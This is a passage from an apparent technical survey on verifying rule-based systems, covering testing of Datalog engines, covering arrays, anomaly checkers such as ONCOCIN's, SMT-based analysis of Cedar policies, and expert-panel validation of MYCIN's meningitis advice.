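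Two of the Soufflé bugs are harder to classify. They involve decimal arithmetic, where rounding can make a result depend on the order of the calculations, and the rules do not fix an order. The developers regard this as an open research problem. It looks like a gap in M, since nobody has specified an order for the engine to follow.

Soufflé can either interpret a program or translate it into C++ and compile it, and queryFuzz can test both modes. An average test took 0.078 seconds with the interpreter and 12 seconds with the compiler, so a tester can run about 150 times as many tests on the interpreter in the same machine time. But an organisation that uses compiled rules also depends on the translation into C++ being correct.

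Many wrong answers come from optimisation. Zhang and colleagues examined 222 bug reports for Soufflé. Of these, 39 were about wrong answers, and faulty optimisations caused 21 of the 39. Their tool, Deopt, prevents optimisations that involve several rules at once by giving the engine one rule at a time, together with the facts that earlier rules have produced. It then compares the final result with that of the whole program. In an example from the engine CozoDB, one arrow runs from node 0 to node 1 and another from node 1 to itself, and the program has to find the nodes from which it is possible to take two steps along the arrows. Both nodes qualify, and CozoDB returned both when given one rule at a time, but it returned only node 1 when given all the rules together. The fault was in a standard shortcut that avoids repeating earlier derivations.

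Deopt found 30 bugs in Soufflé, CozoDB, µZ and DDlog. Thirteen of them caused wrong answers, though developers had confirmed only six of these when Zhang and colleagues published their paper. Zhang and colleagues concluded that queryFuzz might have missed five of the bugs Deopt found, while Deopt could detect 12 of the 13 bugs queryFuzz had found and needed an extension to detect the last.

Researchers have since widened the range of changes a metamorphic test can make. Mansur, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023), in *Dependency Aware Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines*, introduced DLSmith, which can add or remove whole rules and handle negation because it tracks how the rules depend on one another. It found 16 wrong-answer bugs in four of the six engines they tested, and queryFuzz could have found only two of those bugs. *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines* (2026) uses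 a data structure that holds many equivalent versions of a program, and reports a new bug in the engine FlowLog.

All these tools can miss a mistake that affects both runs equally. Suppose an engine treats "below 1,000" as "at most 1,000", as in the benefits office. It will do so with or without a redundant condition, and with one rule or ten, so the outputs will match. Cedar's method could catch this mistake because the model has its own definition of "below".

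### Testing the code for one rule set

Sometimes the question is only whether a particular program carries out a particular set of rules. Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues point out in *Pseudo-exhaustive Verification of Rule Based Systems* (2018) that a simple expression in a rule may correspond to thousands of lines of code. Their group at NIST, the US standards institute, developed a method that tests every combination of the values a decision depends on, without testing every combination of all the inputs.

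A door controller might store 20 yes/no attributes for each person. Its rules open the door to an employee who is trained and on shift, or to a supervisor with a key card. Testing every combination of attributes would take 2^20, or 1,048,576, tests. But each way of opening the door depends on at most three attributes, so a tester can instead try to cover every combination of values for any three attributes.

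The tool for this is a covering array, a list of tests in which any t inputs take every possible combination of values. NIST gives a small example with four yes/no inputs and t = 2. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the tests are 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 across these five tests, whereas testing every combination of all four inputs would take 16.

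With 20 inputs the saving is much larger:

| Coverage of 20 yes/no inputs | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every combination of two inputs | 8 |
| Every combination of three inputs | 18 |
| Every combination of all 20 | 1,048,576 |

There are 1,140 ways to choose three inputs from 20, and each choice has eight combinations of values, which makes 9,120 combinations to cover. Eighteen tests are enough because each test covers 1,140 combinations. Mathematicians had known of an 18-test array for decades, but could not rule out a 17-test array until Hiess and Kampel (2025) did so in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, with the help of a computation that ran almost 512 days.

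Kuhn, Hu and colleagues explain how to use such arrays without a separate oracle in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*. The tester first writes the rules as a list of alternatives, each with at most k conditions. The rules for the door have two alternatives, and k is 3. The tester then prepares two sets of tests. The grant set has one test for each alternative, with the other alternatives false because a supervisor's key card could otherwise open the door and hide a fault in the rule for employees.

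The deny set is a covering array for combinations of k attributes, restricted to people whom the rules keep out, so its size can differ from the 18 in the table. The door should stay shut for every test in this set, so nobody has to work out the expected results one by one. If the programmer forgot to check for training, the code will open the door to an untrained employee on shift. That is a combination of three values, so the deny set must contain it, and the test will reveal the mistake.

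The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any k attributes grows slowly with the total number of attributes. When k is three, 100 yes/no attributes need 45 tests and 300 need 57. The number of tests grows much faster with k and with the number of values each attribute can take. When k is four, 100 attributes with six values each need 12,085 tests.

A slide presentation by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, states that the guarantee assumes every fault depends on t inputs or fewer, in which case testing all combinations of t inputs is as good as exhaustive testing. The rules show how many conditions a correct decision depends on, but a decision made by faulty code may depend on more. If someone left in a shortcut that opens the door to any contractor without a badge at night on a weekend, a test set that covers combinations of three may never include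 all four conditions together. The grant set covers even fewer combinations. It has only one test of the rule for employees, so if the code wrongly excludes contractors from that rule, the test will miss the error unless the employee in it happens to be a contractor.

The evidence for the assumption comes from studies of past failures, which Hiess and Kampel summarise as showing that most failures involve at most four to six inputs, depending on the kind of software. Testing combinations of six is still practical for a small system. For 16 yes/no inputs, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) puts the smallest possible set at between 120 and 179 tests, compared with 65,536 for full testing. But the finding about most failures is statistical and comes from other programs, so it cannot rule out a rarer fault in this one.

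SBA Research also warns about the choice of values to represent each input. A tester of the benefits office's program might treat "income below 1,000" as a yes/no attribute and use 500 for yes and 1,500 for no. Code that mistakenly checks for "at most 1,000" gives the right answer for both values, so it passes every test in the array. Only a test with an income of exactly 1,000 reveals the error.

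## Finding contradictions and gaps within a rule set

An engine that passes every test in the previous section can still give wrong answers if the rules are wrong. A program can find some faults in a rule set by examining the rules alone, without any knowledge of benefits law or medicine. For example, if two rules give the same applicant different final answers, at least one of them is wrong.

### Four kinds of anomaly

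Builders of expert systems called such patterns anomalies. The early tools defined them loosely, so nobody could easily tell which tool checked for what. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, replaced the loose descriptions with definitions in logic. Experts first declare which combinations of facts cannot occur, such as a person being both male and pregnant. Any set of input facts without such a combination is permissible. The definitions are then:

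- A rule is redundant if the system reaches the same final conclusions with or without it, for every permissible set of input facts.
- A rule set is ambivalent if some permissible set of input facts leads to conclusions that cannot hold together.
- A rule set is circular if a chain of its rules can lead back to its own starting point, so that an engine might go round forever.
- A rule set is deficient if some permissible set of input facts leads to no final conclusion.

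Two rules are enough to produce any of these. Most of the examples below come from the 1992 survey. The ambivalence example comes from Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a later review of North American work.

| Anomaly | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If A and B, then C. If A, then C. | Professors with tenure are faculty. Professors are faculty. |
| Ambivalence | If A, then C. If A and B, then D. (C and D cannot both hold.) | Teaching assistants are staff. Teaching assistants who are enrolled are students. (Nobody may be both staff and student.) |
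| Circularity | If A, then B. If B, then A. | People with degrees are graduates. Graduates have degrees. |
| Deficiency | If A is 1, then C. If A is 3, then D. (A can also be 2.) | Small items have a low cost. Large items have a high cost. (Items can also be medium.) |

Someone has to find the cause of each anomaly. The rule about tenured professors may be redundant but harmless. But if the author of the shorter rule left out a condition, deleting the longer rule would leave the faulty one in place. Misspellings also produce anomalies. Preece and colleagues give the example of a rule that concludes someone is a "profesor", which no other rule uses and no user asked for. Circular definitions like the one about degrees are common in working systems, and whether they do harm depends on the engine.

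The benefits office's original pair of rules was both ambivalent and deficient, since some applicants matched both rules and others matched neither. The rule language's two conventions for such cases removed both anomalies without changing the rules. A checker therefore needs to work from the rule semantics, so Preece and colleagues limit their method to rule sets whose meaning is well defined independently of the procedure that runs them.

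### The ONCOCIN table

The rule checker that Suwa and colleagues built for ONCOCIN, the cancer-treatment adviser, is generally considered the first tool of this kind. It groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and makes a table for each group. Suwa and colleagues print the table for the rules that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. They checked these rules after somebody had added one and deleted another.

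The rules for this dose depend on three parameters. One records whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a reduced dose. The others are the number of the current treatment cycle and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The rules never mention any cycle number except 1, so the checker needs only the values "1" and "other" for each of these. Three parameters with two values each make eight combinations:

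| | Blood counts good | Treatment cycle | Cycles since radiation | Dose according to the rules | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | Rule 80: 250 mg/m² | |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | Rules 67 and 667: 250 mg/m², reduced for blood counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C4 | no | 1 | other | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | other | 1 | Rule 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower | |
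| C6 | no | other | 1 | Rule 600: as in C5. Rule 69: as in C5, but reduced for blood counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | other | other | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C8 | no | other | other | none | missing rule |

Rule 76 requires only good blood counts, so it also matches C1 and C5, where other rules give different doses. The checker reports no conflict there because rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN uses only when every ordinary rule has failed.

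In the C6 conflict, blood counts call for a lower dose, but rule 600 makes no reduction for them. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which of the two conflicting rules it tried first.

The two missing rules look like a single oversight, since both concern patients with poor blood counts who are past the first cycle after radiation and differ only in the treatment cycle. For each gap, the checker can draft a rule in English with the dose left blank. A specialist then fills in the dose or rejects the rule.

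The checker looks for several kinds of inconsistency, but Suwa and colleagues regard only conflict as certain to be an error. Rules 67 and 667 do no harm in ONCOCIN as long as they agree, but someone may later revise one and forget the other. In a system that adds up evidence for a conclusion, two copies of a rule would count the same evidence twice.

Gaps in a rule set can be harmless because some combinations of conditions never occur. Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant males, who are impossible by definition, and alcoholic infants, who do not occur in practice. A program that has only the rules cannot distinguish these combinations from real omissions, so the checker shows its findings to an expert.

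The ONCOCIN team ran the checker periodically while writing the rules. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which generally arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination. While discussing why the combination made no sense, the team realised that several yes/no parameters were really different values of one parameter. Suwa and colleagues give no counts of the errors, so their account shows that the checker was useful to its builders but not what share of the faults it caught.

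### Larger rule sets

A table for p parameters with v values each has v^p rows, so thirty yes/no parameters produce more than a billion rows. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its rules came with contexts that divided them into groups. Many rule sets do not divide into such small groups. Preece and colleagues had two in which more than 90 per cent of the rules would have gone into a single table.

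Their own tool, COVER, avoids listing every row by combining only parameters that the existing rules connect and starting with the smallest combinations. If it finds that no rule covers a pair of values, it does not list every larger combination that contains the pair. For a set of 162 rules with 16 parameters of six values each, the full table would have 6^16 rows, or about 2.8 trillion. (The survey prints 1.7 × 10^13, which is 6^17.) COVER examined about 168,000 combinations. However, it may miss a gap that involves two parameters if no rule connects them.

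ONCOCIN's checker also compares rules only within a table, so it misses anomalies that arise along a chain of rules. Suppose one rule says that professors have PhDs, another that people with PhDs are graduates, and a third that professors are graduates. The third rule is redundant because it follows from the first two, even though no two of the rules are duplicates. EVA, a tool from Lockheed, could detect this by removing a rule, assuming its conditions, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. Checking chains is slow. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, took ten hours to check 570 rules.

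Both KB-Reducer and COVER found faults in systems already in use. Preece reports that Boeing analysed seven systems with a version of KB-Reducer, and that COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The COVER checks that needed the least computation found the highest percentage of the faults. These checks look for simple defects, such as a condition that no input can satisfy, and their running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

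A table handles numbers badly unless the rules mention very few values, as with ONCOCIN's cycles. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), which deals with a standard notation for business decisions, treats rules as shapes instead. With income on one axis and savings on the other, each of the benefits office's original rules covers a region of the plane. Where two regions overlap, both rules apply to the same applicants, and an uncovered region is a gap. Reporting whole regions also keeps the list of findings short. In one test, the paper's tool reported 518 missing rules, while Signavio, a commercial editor, reported 43,552.

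### Searching for a counterexample

Current tools often use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for the search. This is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. The theories are built-in methods for reasoning about the data types that programs use, which according to *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* include numbers, strings, records and finite sets.

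To check a property of a rule set, a tool translates the rules into constraints and adds the constraint that the property fails. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds in every case, including those nobody thought to test.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example in CEL, a language for writing conditions in policies. An engineer assumes that every network request uses either a port above 1024 or a port no higher than 80. The tool searches for a port that meets neither condition and returns 81.

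For the benefits office's original rules, two queries are enough. One is for an income of at least 1,000 with savings of at most 16,000, which neither rule covers. The other is for an income below 1,000 with savings above 16,000, which both rules cover. The solver treats income and savings as unknown numbers, so it can answer without listing any incomes. It can still take exponentially long in the worst case, but it often eliminates huge groups of cases in one step.

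### From a policy to a counterexample

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, follows one policy through the whole process. SymCert is a framework from Amazon for building analyses of policies in Cedar, the access-control language whose engine the previous section described. The policy belongs to an imaginary online learning platform and lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"take",
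       resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

In the schema, which describes the platform's data, every course has a level, and courses and categories can belong to categories. The analysis checks whether the policy denies every request. Such a policy would be useless, and its author would presumably have made a mistake.

The tool treats the requested course as an unknown. Put into words, it asks the solver for a course and a set of categories such that:

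- the course is in CS;
- the course's level is "100";
- CS is not inside itself;
- if the course is in CS, it is also in every category that contains CS.

The conditions on the course's category and level come from the policy. The conditions on CS itself rule out arrangements that could not occur in the platform's data.

The solver finds a solution with a course called "Lean 101", which has level 100 and belongs to the categories CS and All. But the solution also puts every category inside All, including All itself. The constraints allow this because they forbid circles only for CS, the one category that the policy mentions. Forbidding them for every category would require a different kind of constraint, and solvers may run out of time or return "unknown" on it.

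SymCert therefore repairs the solution. It keeps only the memberships of the items that the policy can consult, so All is no longer inside itself. It must also make the solution finite, because a solver describes memberships and levels as functions that cover every conceivable course and category, whereas a real platform has a limited number. SymCert keeps only the items that appear in the policy, the request or the solver's description of the data.

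The result is an ordinary request in which Alice asks to take Lean 101, a level-100 CS course. Cedar allows it, so the policy does not deny everything. A developer can confirm this by running the request through the engine.

If no request can satisfy a policy's conditions, the policy can't allow anything. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that permits refunds to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", though each customer has only one tier. The policy's author meant "or".

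### What the analyses find

Torlak built and verified five analyses from a service at Amazon. Each one turns a property into a search for a request that breaks it:

| Property | Request that would break it |
|---|---|
| The policies deny everything | One that they allow |
| The policies allow everything | One that they deny |
| Set B allows everything that set A allows | One that A allows and B denies |
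| Sets A and B allow the same requests | One that only A or only B allows |
| Sets A and B never allow the same request | One that both allow |

The list contains no check for ambivalence or deficiency. Neither can occur in Cedar's decisions, because a forbid always overrides a permit and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. Mistakes in writing policies instead result in policies that have no effect or the wrong effect. In another of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permit has no effect because the forbid covers every request it would allow.

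Comparing two sets of policies is useful when someone rewrites them. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source toolkit in June 2025, describes a photo-sharing application. Its original policy lets users view a photo if they own it or if it is a public image file. A developer splits this into three shorter policies: the first permits owners to view their photos, the second permits everyone to view image files, and the third forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new set allows less than the original. The third policy also applies to owners, so they can no longer view their own private photos. Making it an exception to the second policy fixes this, and the tool then proves that the new set is equivalent to the original.

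Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers published. The applications contain 57 policies in all, and the tool made 1,527 queries about them. The median query for each application took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and no application needed more than about seven seconds in total. In three of the applications, the tool found possible authoring mistakes, namely redundant policies and policies that other policies made ineffective. One of the three was TinyTodo, the to-do list application from the previous section.

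The examples have at most 15 policies each, so the times are weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for an organisation with thousands. The findings are only possible mistakes, since an author may keep a redundant policy on purpose. Still, they appear in published teaching examples written by people who knew the language unusually well.

The speed of the analysis depends partly on which features Cedar leaves out. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its policies translate into constraints that solvers can always decide in principle. Amazon's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier events. InfoQ (2026) reports that policies with such conditions cannot use Cedar's automated analysis, which is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language.

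A solver can also be used to choose test cases. *CUTECat* (2024) does this for Catala, a programming language for legislation. The tool runs the program on one case, records which conditions determined the outcome, and uses a solver to find a case that would take a different path. It looks for errors such as division by zero and for places where the encoded law gives no answer or conflicting answers. It generated 186,390 tests in less than seven hours for the French housing benefits, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala including the specification.

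### Proving the analyser correct

An analyser may report a counterexample that could never happen, which wastes a developer's time, or it may approve a policy that has a real one. The second error is worse because the approval gives developers no reason to look further.

Either error can come from a small mistake in the translation. Cedar ignores policies that fail during evaluation. If the translation instead treated a failing forbid policy as a match, the analyser would conclude that certain requests are always denied when the real engine allows them. Torlak reports that handling such failures and simplifying the constraints both led to subtle bugs during SymCert's development, which the proofs caught.

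The central theorem says that a policy and its translation give the same result on the same input. Torlak first tried to prove this directly, in another verification language, and produced about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar. The proof was fragile and none of it could be reused elsewhere. The Lean version splits the theorem into two simpler properties:

- If every input is already known, the translation produces the same result as Cedar.
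- Filling in the unknowns before translating gives the same result as translating first and filling them in afterwards.

The theorem follows from these properties. By the second, filling in the unknowns in the translated policy is the same as translating it with the values already in place. By the first, that translation gives Cedar's own result. This final step takes four lines in Lean, but the supporting work has 21,747 lines of proof for 2,239 lines of model, and the proofs took 505 hours. Proving all five analyses then took another seven hours.

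One check tests whether a set of policies denies every request. The proofs show that if the check passes, Cedar denies every request, and that if it returns a counterexample, Cedar allows that request. Torlak calls the first property soundness and the second completeness. Zelkova, Amazon's older analyser for a different policy language, runs a billion times a day. It is sound but not complete, so some of its counterexamples may be false alarms.

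SymCert's guarantees assume that the solver is correct, which SymCert does not prove. They also cover only well-formed data, which Cedar's documentation defines as data with no references to missing items and no cycles among groups. For example, if a policy mentions a category that someone has deleted from the database, the policy may fail during evaluation, and the verdict may no longer apply.

The theorems apply to the Lean version of the analyser and the Lean definition of Cedar. Amazon runs a Rust translation of the analyser, which developers compare with the Lean version in daily random tests. Developers test the production analyser and engine against their Lean models but have not proved that they match, although AWS says the proof ensures that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production".

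### Consistent rules that are wrong

Suppose the benefits office rewrites its rules so that they no longer depend on any conventions:

- Grant the benefit if income is below 1,000 and savings are at most 16,000.
- Refuse it if income is at least 1,000 or savings exceed 16,000.

Every applicant now matches exactly one rule, so the two rules never conflict and leave no gaps. Neither rule is redundant, and no chain of rules leads back to its start. A solver could prove all of this. But the law sets the income limit at 1,200 and the rules set it lower, so the office still refuses an applicant with an income of 1,100 who is entitled to the money.

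The same proof would succeed if the limit in both rules were an absurd value such as 1,200 or 12, so it is not evidence that the limit is correct. Preece describes this as a fundamental limitation of anomaly checkers, which examine the form of the rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world.

A solver can find the error if someone gives it a property to check from outside the rules. Google's tool accepts such properties as assumptions and assertions. In its example, the assumption is that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy rejects it. The tool finds that the policy allows one such request, for a privileged program in the live system. In Cedar, a policy author can often write the requirement as another policy, as *AutoCedar* (2026) does, and check that the actual policies allow nothing beyond it.

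The benefits office could state the property that anyone with an income below 1,200 and savings of at most 16,000 must receive the benefit. The solver would then produce an applicant with an income of, say, 1,100 whom the rules refuse. The check finds this error only because somebody took the income limit from the law. If they had copied it from the rules instead, the property would use 1,000, and the solver would confirm that the rules satisfy it.

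## Comparing the rules with the domain they describe

The benefits office can correct its income limit by looking up the figure in the statute. Many rule sets have no such text to check against, and even a statute needs interpretation in some cases.

The rules condition is harder to test than the engine condition, mainly because no comparable model computes D, the right answer in the domain. Cedar's developers could compare their engine with a Lean model on millions of requests because the model computes M, the answer that the policies prescribe, for any request. Testers have to obtain D case by case, by asking experts or working it out from a text.

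### Systems without written requirements

Rules can be free of contradictions and gaps and still omit something that users need. Suppose the law exempts carers from the savings limit, but nobody told the programmer. The office's rules still give every applicant exactly one answer, so an anomaly checker finds nothing. A proof that the engine follows the rules would be sound, but it wouldn't stop the office from wrongly turning away carers whose savings exceed the limit.

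Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, explains that a missing requirement is cheap to add while the requirements are still on paper, but "ruinously expensive" to correct if nobody notices it until programmers have written the system and are testing its parts together. Rushby also quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who complained that the rules one gets by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then add a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules do not handle, so the rule set covers the cases that somebody has already met.

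Expert systems often had no written requirements. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, report a survey with 70 respondents, nearly all of them developers. Most of their systems were for diagnosis, mainly in aerospace, and 52 per cent of the systems had no documented requirements. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, concludes that nobody can verify or validate a system without them. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), like Morell, are less strict. They hold, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, that developers can still compare such a system with experts or users, but with nothing else.

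Sixty per cent of the respondents named validating the knowledge as a problem. The only problem named more often was working out how much of the system their tests covered (63 per cent). Nineteen per cent named validating the engine, according to a table in which Tsai and colleagues summarise this survey and one other. The gap fits the view that the rules are harder to check than the engine, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because most of the developers used a ready-made engine. Those who assume that the supplier has verified the engine will not report trouble verifying it themselves.

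The percentages may not all be of the same group. The same table gives 86 per cent for trouble with certainty factors, the numbers that some systems attach to uncertain conclusions, but Kelley and colleagues call this the least cited problem because only seven respondents said their systems used such factors. Six out of seven is 86 per cent, so the table may mix percentages of all respondents with percentages of the few to whom a question applied.

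Most respondents had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the expert, but 62 per cent judged it less accurate. Users gave lower estimates of performance than developers did. Even so, 96 per cent of those with an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as ordinary software. Without written requirements, it is hard to know what standard respondents were using.

Fifty-nine per cent of the respondents had the expert check the rules. This check is less reliable than it may seem, because experts often do not solve problems in the way they think they do and may approve a rule that differs from their own practice. Kelley and colleagues cite the "knowledge engineering paradox", which holds that experts become less able to describe their knowledge as they become more competent. Faults can also go unnoticed by people who have known a system for years. When the Federal Highway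 Administration analysed PAMEX, a road-maintenance system with 327 rules, using mostly pen and paper, it found programming errors that neither the developers nor the users knew about.

### MYCIN against the physicians

A tester can avoid some of these problems by comparing answers instead of asking experts to read rules. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) did this for MYCIN's recommendations for treating meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Physicians often have to prescribe drugs for it before the laboratory identifies the cause.

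A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Written summaries of the cases went to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project: five specialists on the faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The eight people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the patient had received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

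Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a program. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had lacked this precaution, which made its results hard to interpret. Each judge first wrote their own recommendation for the case, then classified each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

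| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
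| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received acceptable ratings 65 per cent of the time, more than any human prescriber, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. It led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so we can safely conclude only that it performed about as well as good specialists. In an engine test, any score below 100 per cent means a bug, but here nobody came near 100 per cent because the judges disagreed with each other.

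The last column uses a different standard: whether the drugs would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found. This is closer to a fact about the patient, but it rewards heavy prescribing. The hospital's physicians never missed a treatable cause, and they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and lead to further infections, which this standard does not count.

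Five of the seven misses in the column occurred in one case of tuberculous meningitis. All five prescribers who missed anything missed this case, including the two faculty specialists with the highest overall ratings. Competence evidently varies from case to case, even among the best prescribers.

The choice of judges also mattered because MYCIN's rules came partly from specialists' clinical experience. If the same specialists had judged its prescriptions, their agreement might have shown only that the programmers had copied the rules down correctly. Using a solver to confirm an income limit has the same problem if somebody took that limit from the rules themselves.

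Ten cases can easily miss rare errors. If a rule set gives the wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases, ten cases drawn at random will all come out right about 90 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 random cases without an error. An automatic oracle can check that many in moments, but in this study ten cases required 800 expert ratings.

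The physician also picked hard cases rather than random ones. Rushby points out that reliability depends on how people use a system. For example, the same text editor might have a 0.97 probability of running for eight hours without failing when a secretary uses it, but 0.83 when a hacker does. Yu and colleagues thought that the judges would probably have agreed more often about routine cases, so MYCIN's 65 per cent is not an estimate of its performance on ordinary patients.

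The study also compared the program's actual output, E, with D. An unacceptable prescription could have come from either the engine or the rules. In the three cases where a majority of judges did not approve the prescription, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, and several judges wanted a different drug or a second one. This looks like a disagreement about treatment, which would be a problem with the rules rather than the engine, but confirming that would require tracing the program's reasoning.

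### Estimating the right answer from several experts

In *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000) later tried to turn this kind of evaluation into a general method. They define the target as the set of all pairs of an input and a right answer to it, and assume that nobody has direct access to this set. An expert's knowledge is another set of such pairs. It is consistent if all its pairs belong to the target, and complete if it has an answer for every input that the target covers.

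Knauf and colleagues estimate the target by pooling the pairs of all the experts. The pool equals the target if no expert ever gives a wrong answer and the experts together know every right one. They assume this in their theory, but their procedure is more cautious because they also assess how far to trust each expert on each case.

The experts first solve a set of test cases, and so does the system. Someone removes the names, shuffles the solutions and gives them all back to the same experts, who rate each one and state how certain they are. The system's validity on a case is then a weighted average of its ratings:

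validity = sum of (competence × certainty × rating) ÷ sum of (competence × certainty)

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the sums run over the experts. Suppose three experts rate the system's answer 1, 1 and 0. The first two each have a competence of 0.8 on this case and a certainty of 1, while the third has a competence of 0.4 and a certainty of 0.5. Multiplying competence by certainty gives weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so the validity is 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89. An unweighted average would be about 0.67.

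An expert's competence figure for a case falls if they answer "I don't know", give their own anonymous solution bad marks after seeing the others, or rate solutions with little certainty. It also falls if colleagues give their solution bad marks. Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002), in *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, name this weighting by competence as one of two main differences from the MYCIN evaluation, which gave every judge the same weight. The other is that their framework uses a single panel both to solve the cases and to rate the solutions.

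The weighting is a sensible way to handle specialists who are excellent in general and wrong about tuberculosis, but it relies on colleagues to recognise the right answer. Five of the nine human prescriptions in the tuberculosis case were ineffective. If those nine prescribers had formed the panel, the majority might have given bad marks to the ones who prescribed effective treatment, who would then have been given less weight. The method guards against this by showing everyone all the solutions before they rate them, so a physician who had not thought of tuberculosis could recognise it in a colleague's answer and mark their own answer down. Whether people do so often enough has to be tested empirically.

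Knauf and colleagues also use the ratings to find faulty rules. A rule's validity is the average validity of the test cases in which the system used it. If some other answer to those cases was rated higher than the system's, they call the rule "guilty" and replace it with rules that give the better answer. They look for guilty rules only among those that state a final conclusion, so if the mistake lies earlier in a chain of rules, they may replace the wrong rule.

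The test cases also come from the rules. For each number that a rule compares with a fixed value, the 2002 method tests that value, one slightly below it and one slightly above. For the benefits office, this means an income of exactly 1,000 and incomes just on either side. These cases would expose the wrong limit, since an expert who knows the law would grant the benefit to someone just above 1,000. The method is unlikely to expose the missing exemption for carers, because it derives its cases from the rules and no rule mentions carers.

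### What disagreement does to the standard

Tsai and colleagues remark that experts who serve as oracles often disagree. The implication for the rules condition depends on what the experts disagree about.

Some disagreements between experts can be settled later by evidence. If the laboratory finds tuberculosis, the physicians who ruled it out were mistaken. In such cases D existed all along, and the experts' judgments were imperfect measurements of it. Consulting more experts, or weighting their judgments better, may bring the estimate closer to the truth.

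Some disagreements between experts remain even after all the facts are known. In one of the MYCIN cases, the infection turned out to be meningococcus, a common cause of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN had prescribed penicillin, and so had four of the eight judges. The other four wanted to give chloramphenicol as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The later identification does not show whether the second drug was a reasonable precaution at the time, because that depends on how one weighs the risk of missing another organism against the harm of an unnecessary drug.

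For cases like this, it makes more sense to require M(R, x) to belong to a set A(x) of acceptable answers than to equal a single right answer D(x). Somebody then has to decide what belongs in A(x). MYCIN's penicillin passes if one specialist's recommendation is enough, as it is under pooling, but fails if at least five of the eight judges must accept it. Further study of meningitis won't show which requirement is correct.

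The drawback of the lenient version is that A(x) can only grow as experts join the panel, so with enough specialists nearly any treatment will have a supporter. If the experts must be unanimous, adding more of them can only shrink A(x). In a disputed case it may become empty, and then no rule set could satisfy the condition.

An organisation can also decide for itself which answers count as correct. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, recommend the flight technique panels that NASA had used in earlier programmes as an excellent way to verify rules. If a panel records one agreed answer to each question, testers can compare the rules with those answers. But this only verifies the rules against the record, which serves as a specification. If the panel was wrong about the spacecraft, rules that match the record will be wrong in the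 same way.

### Turning a statute into rules

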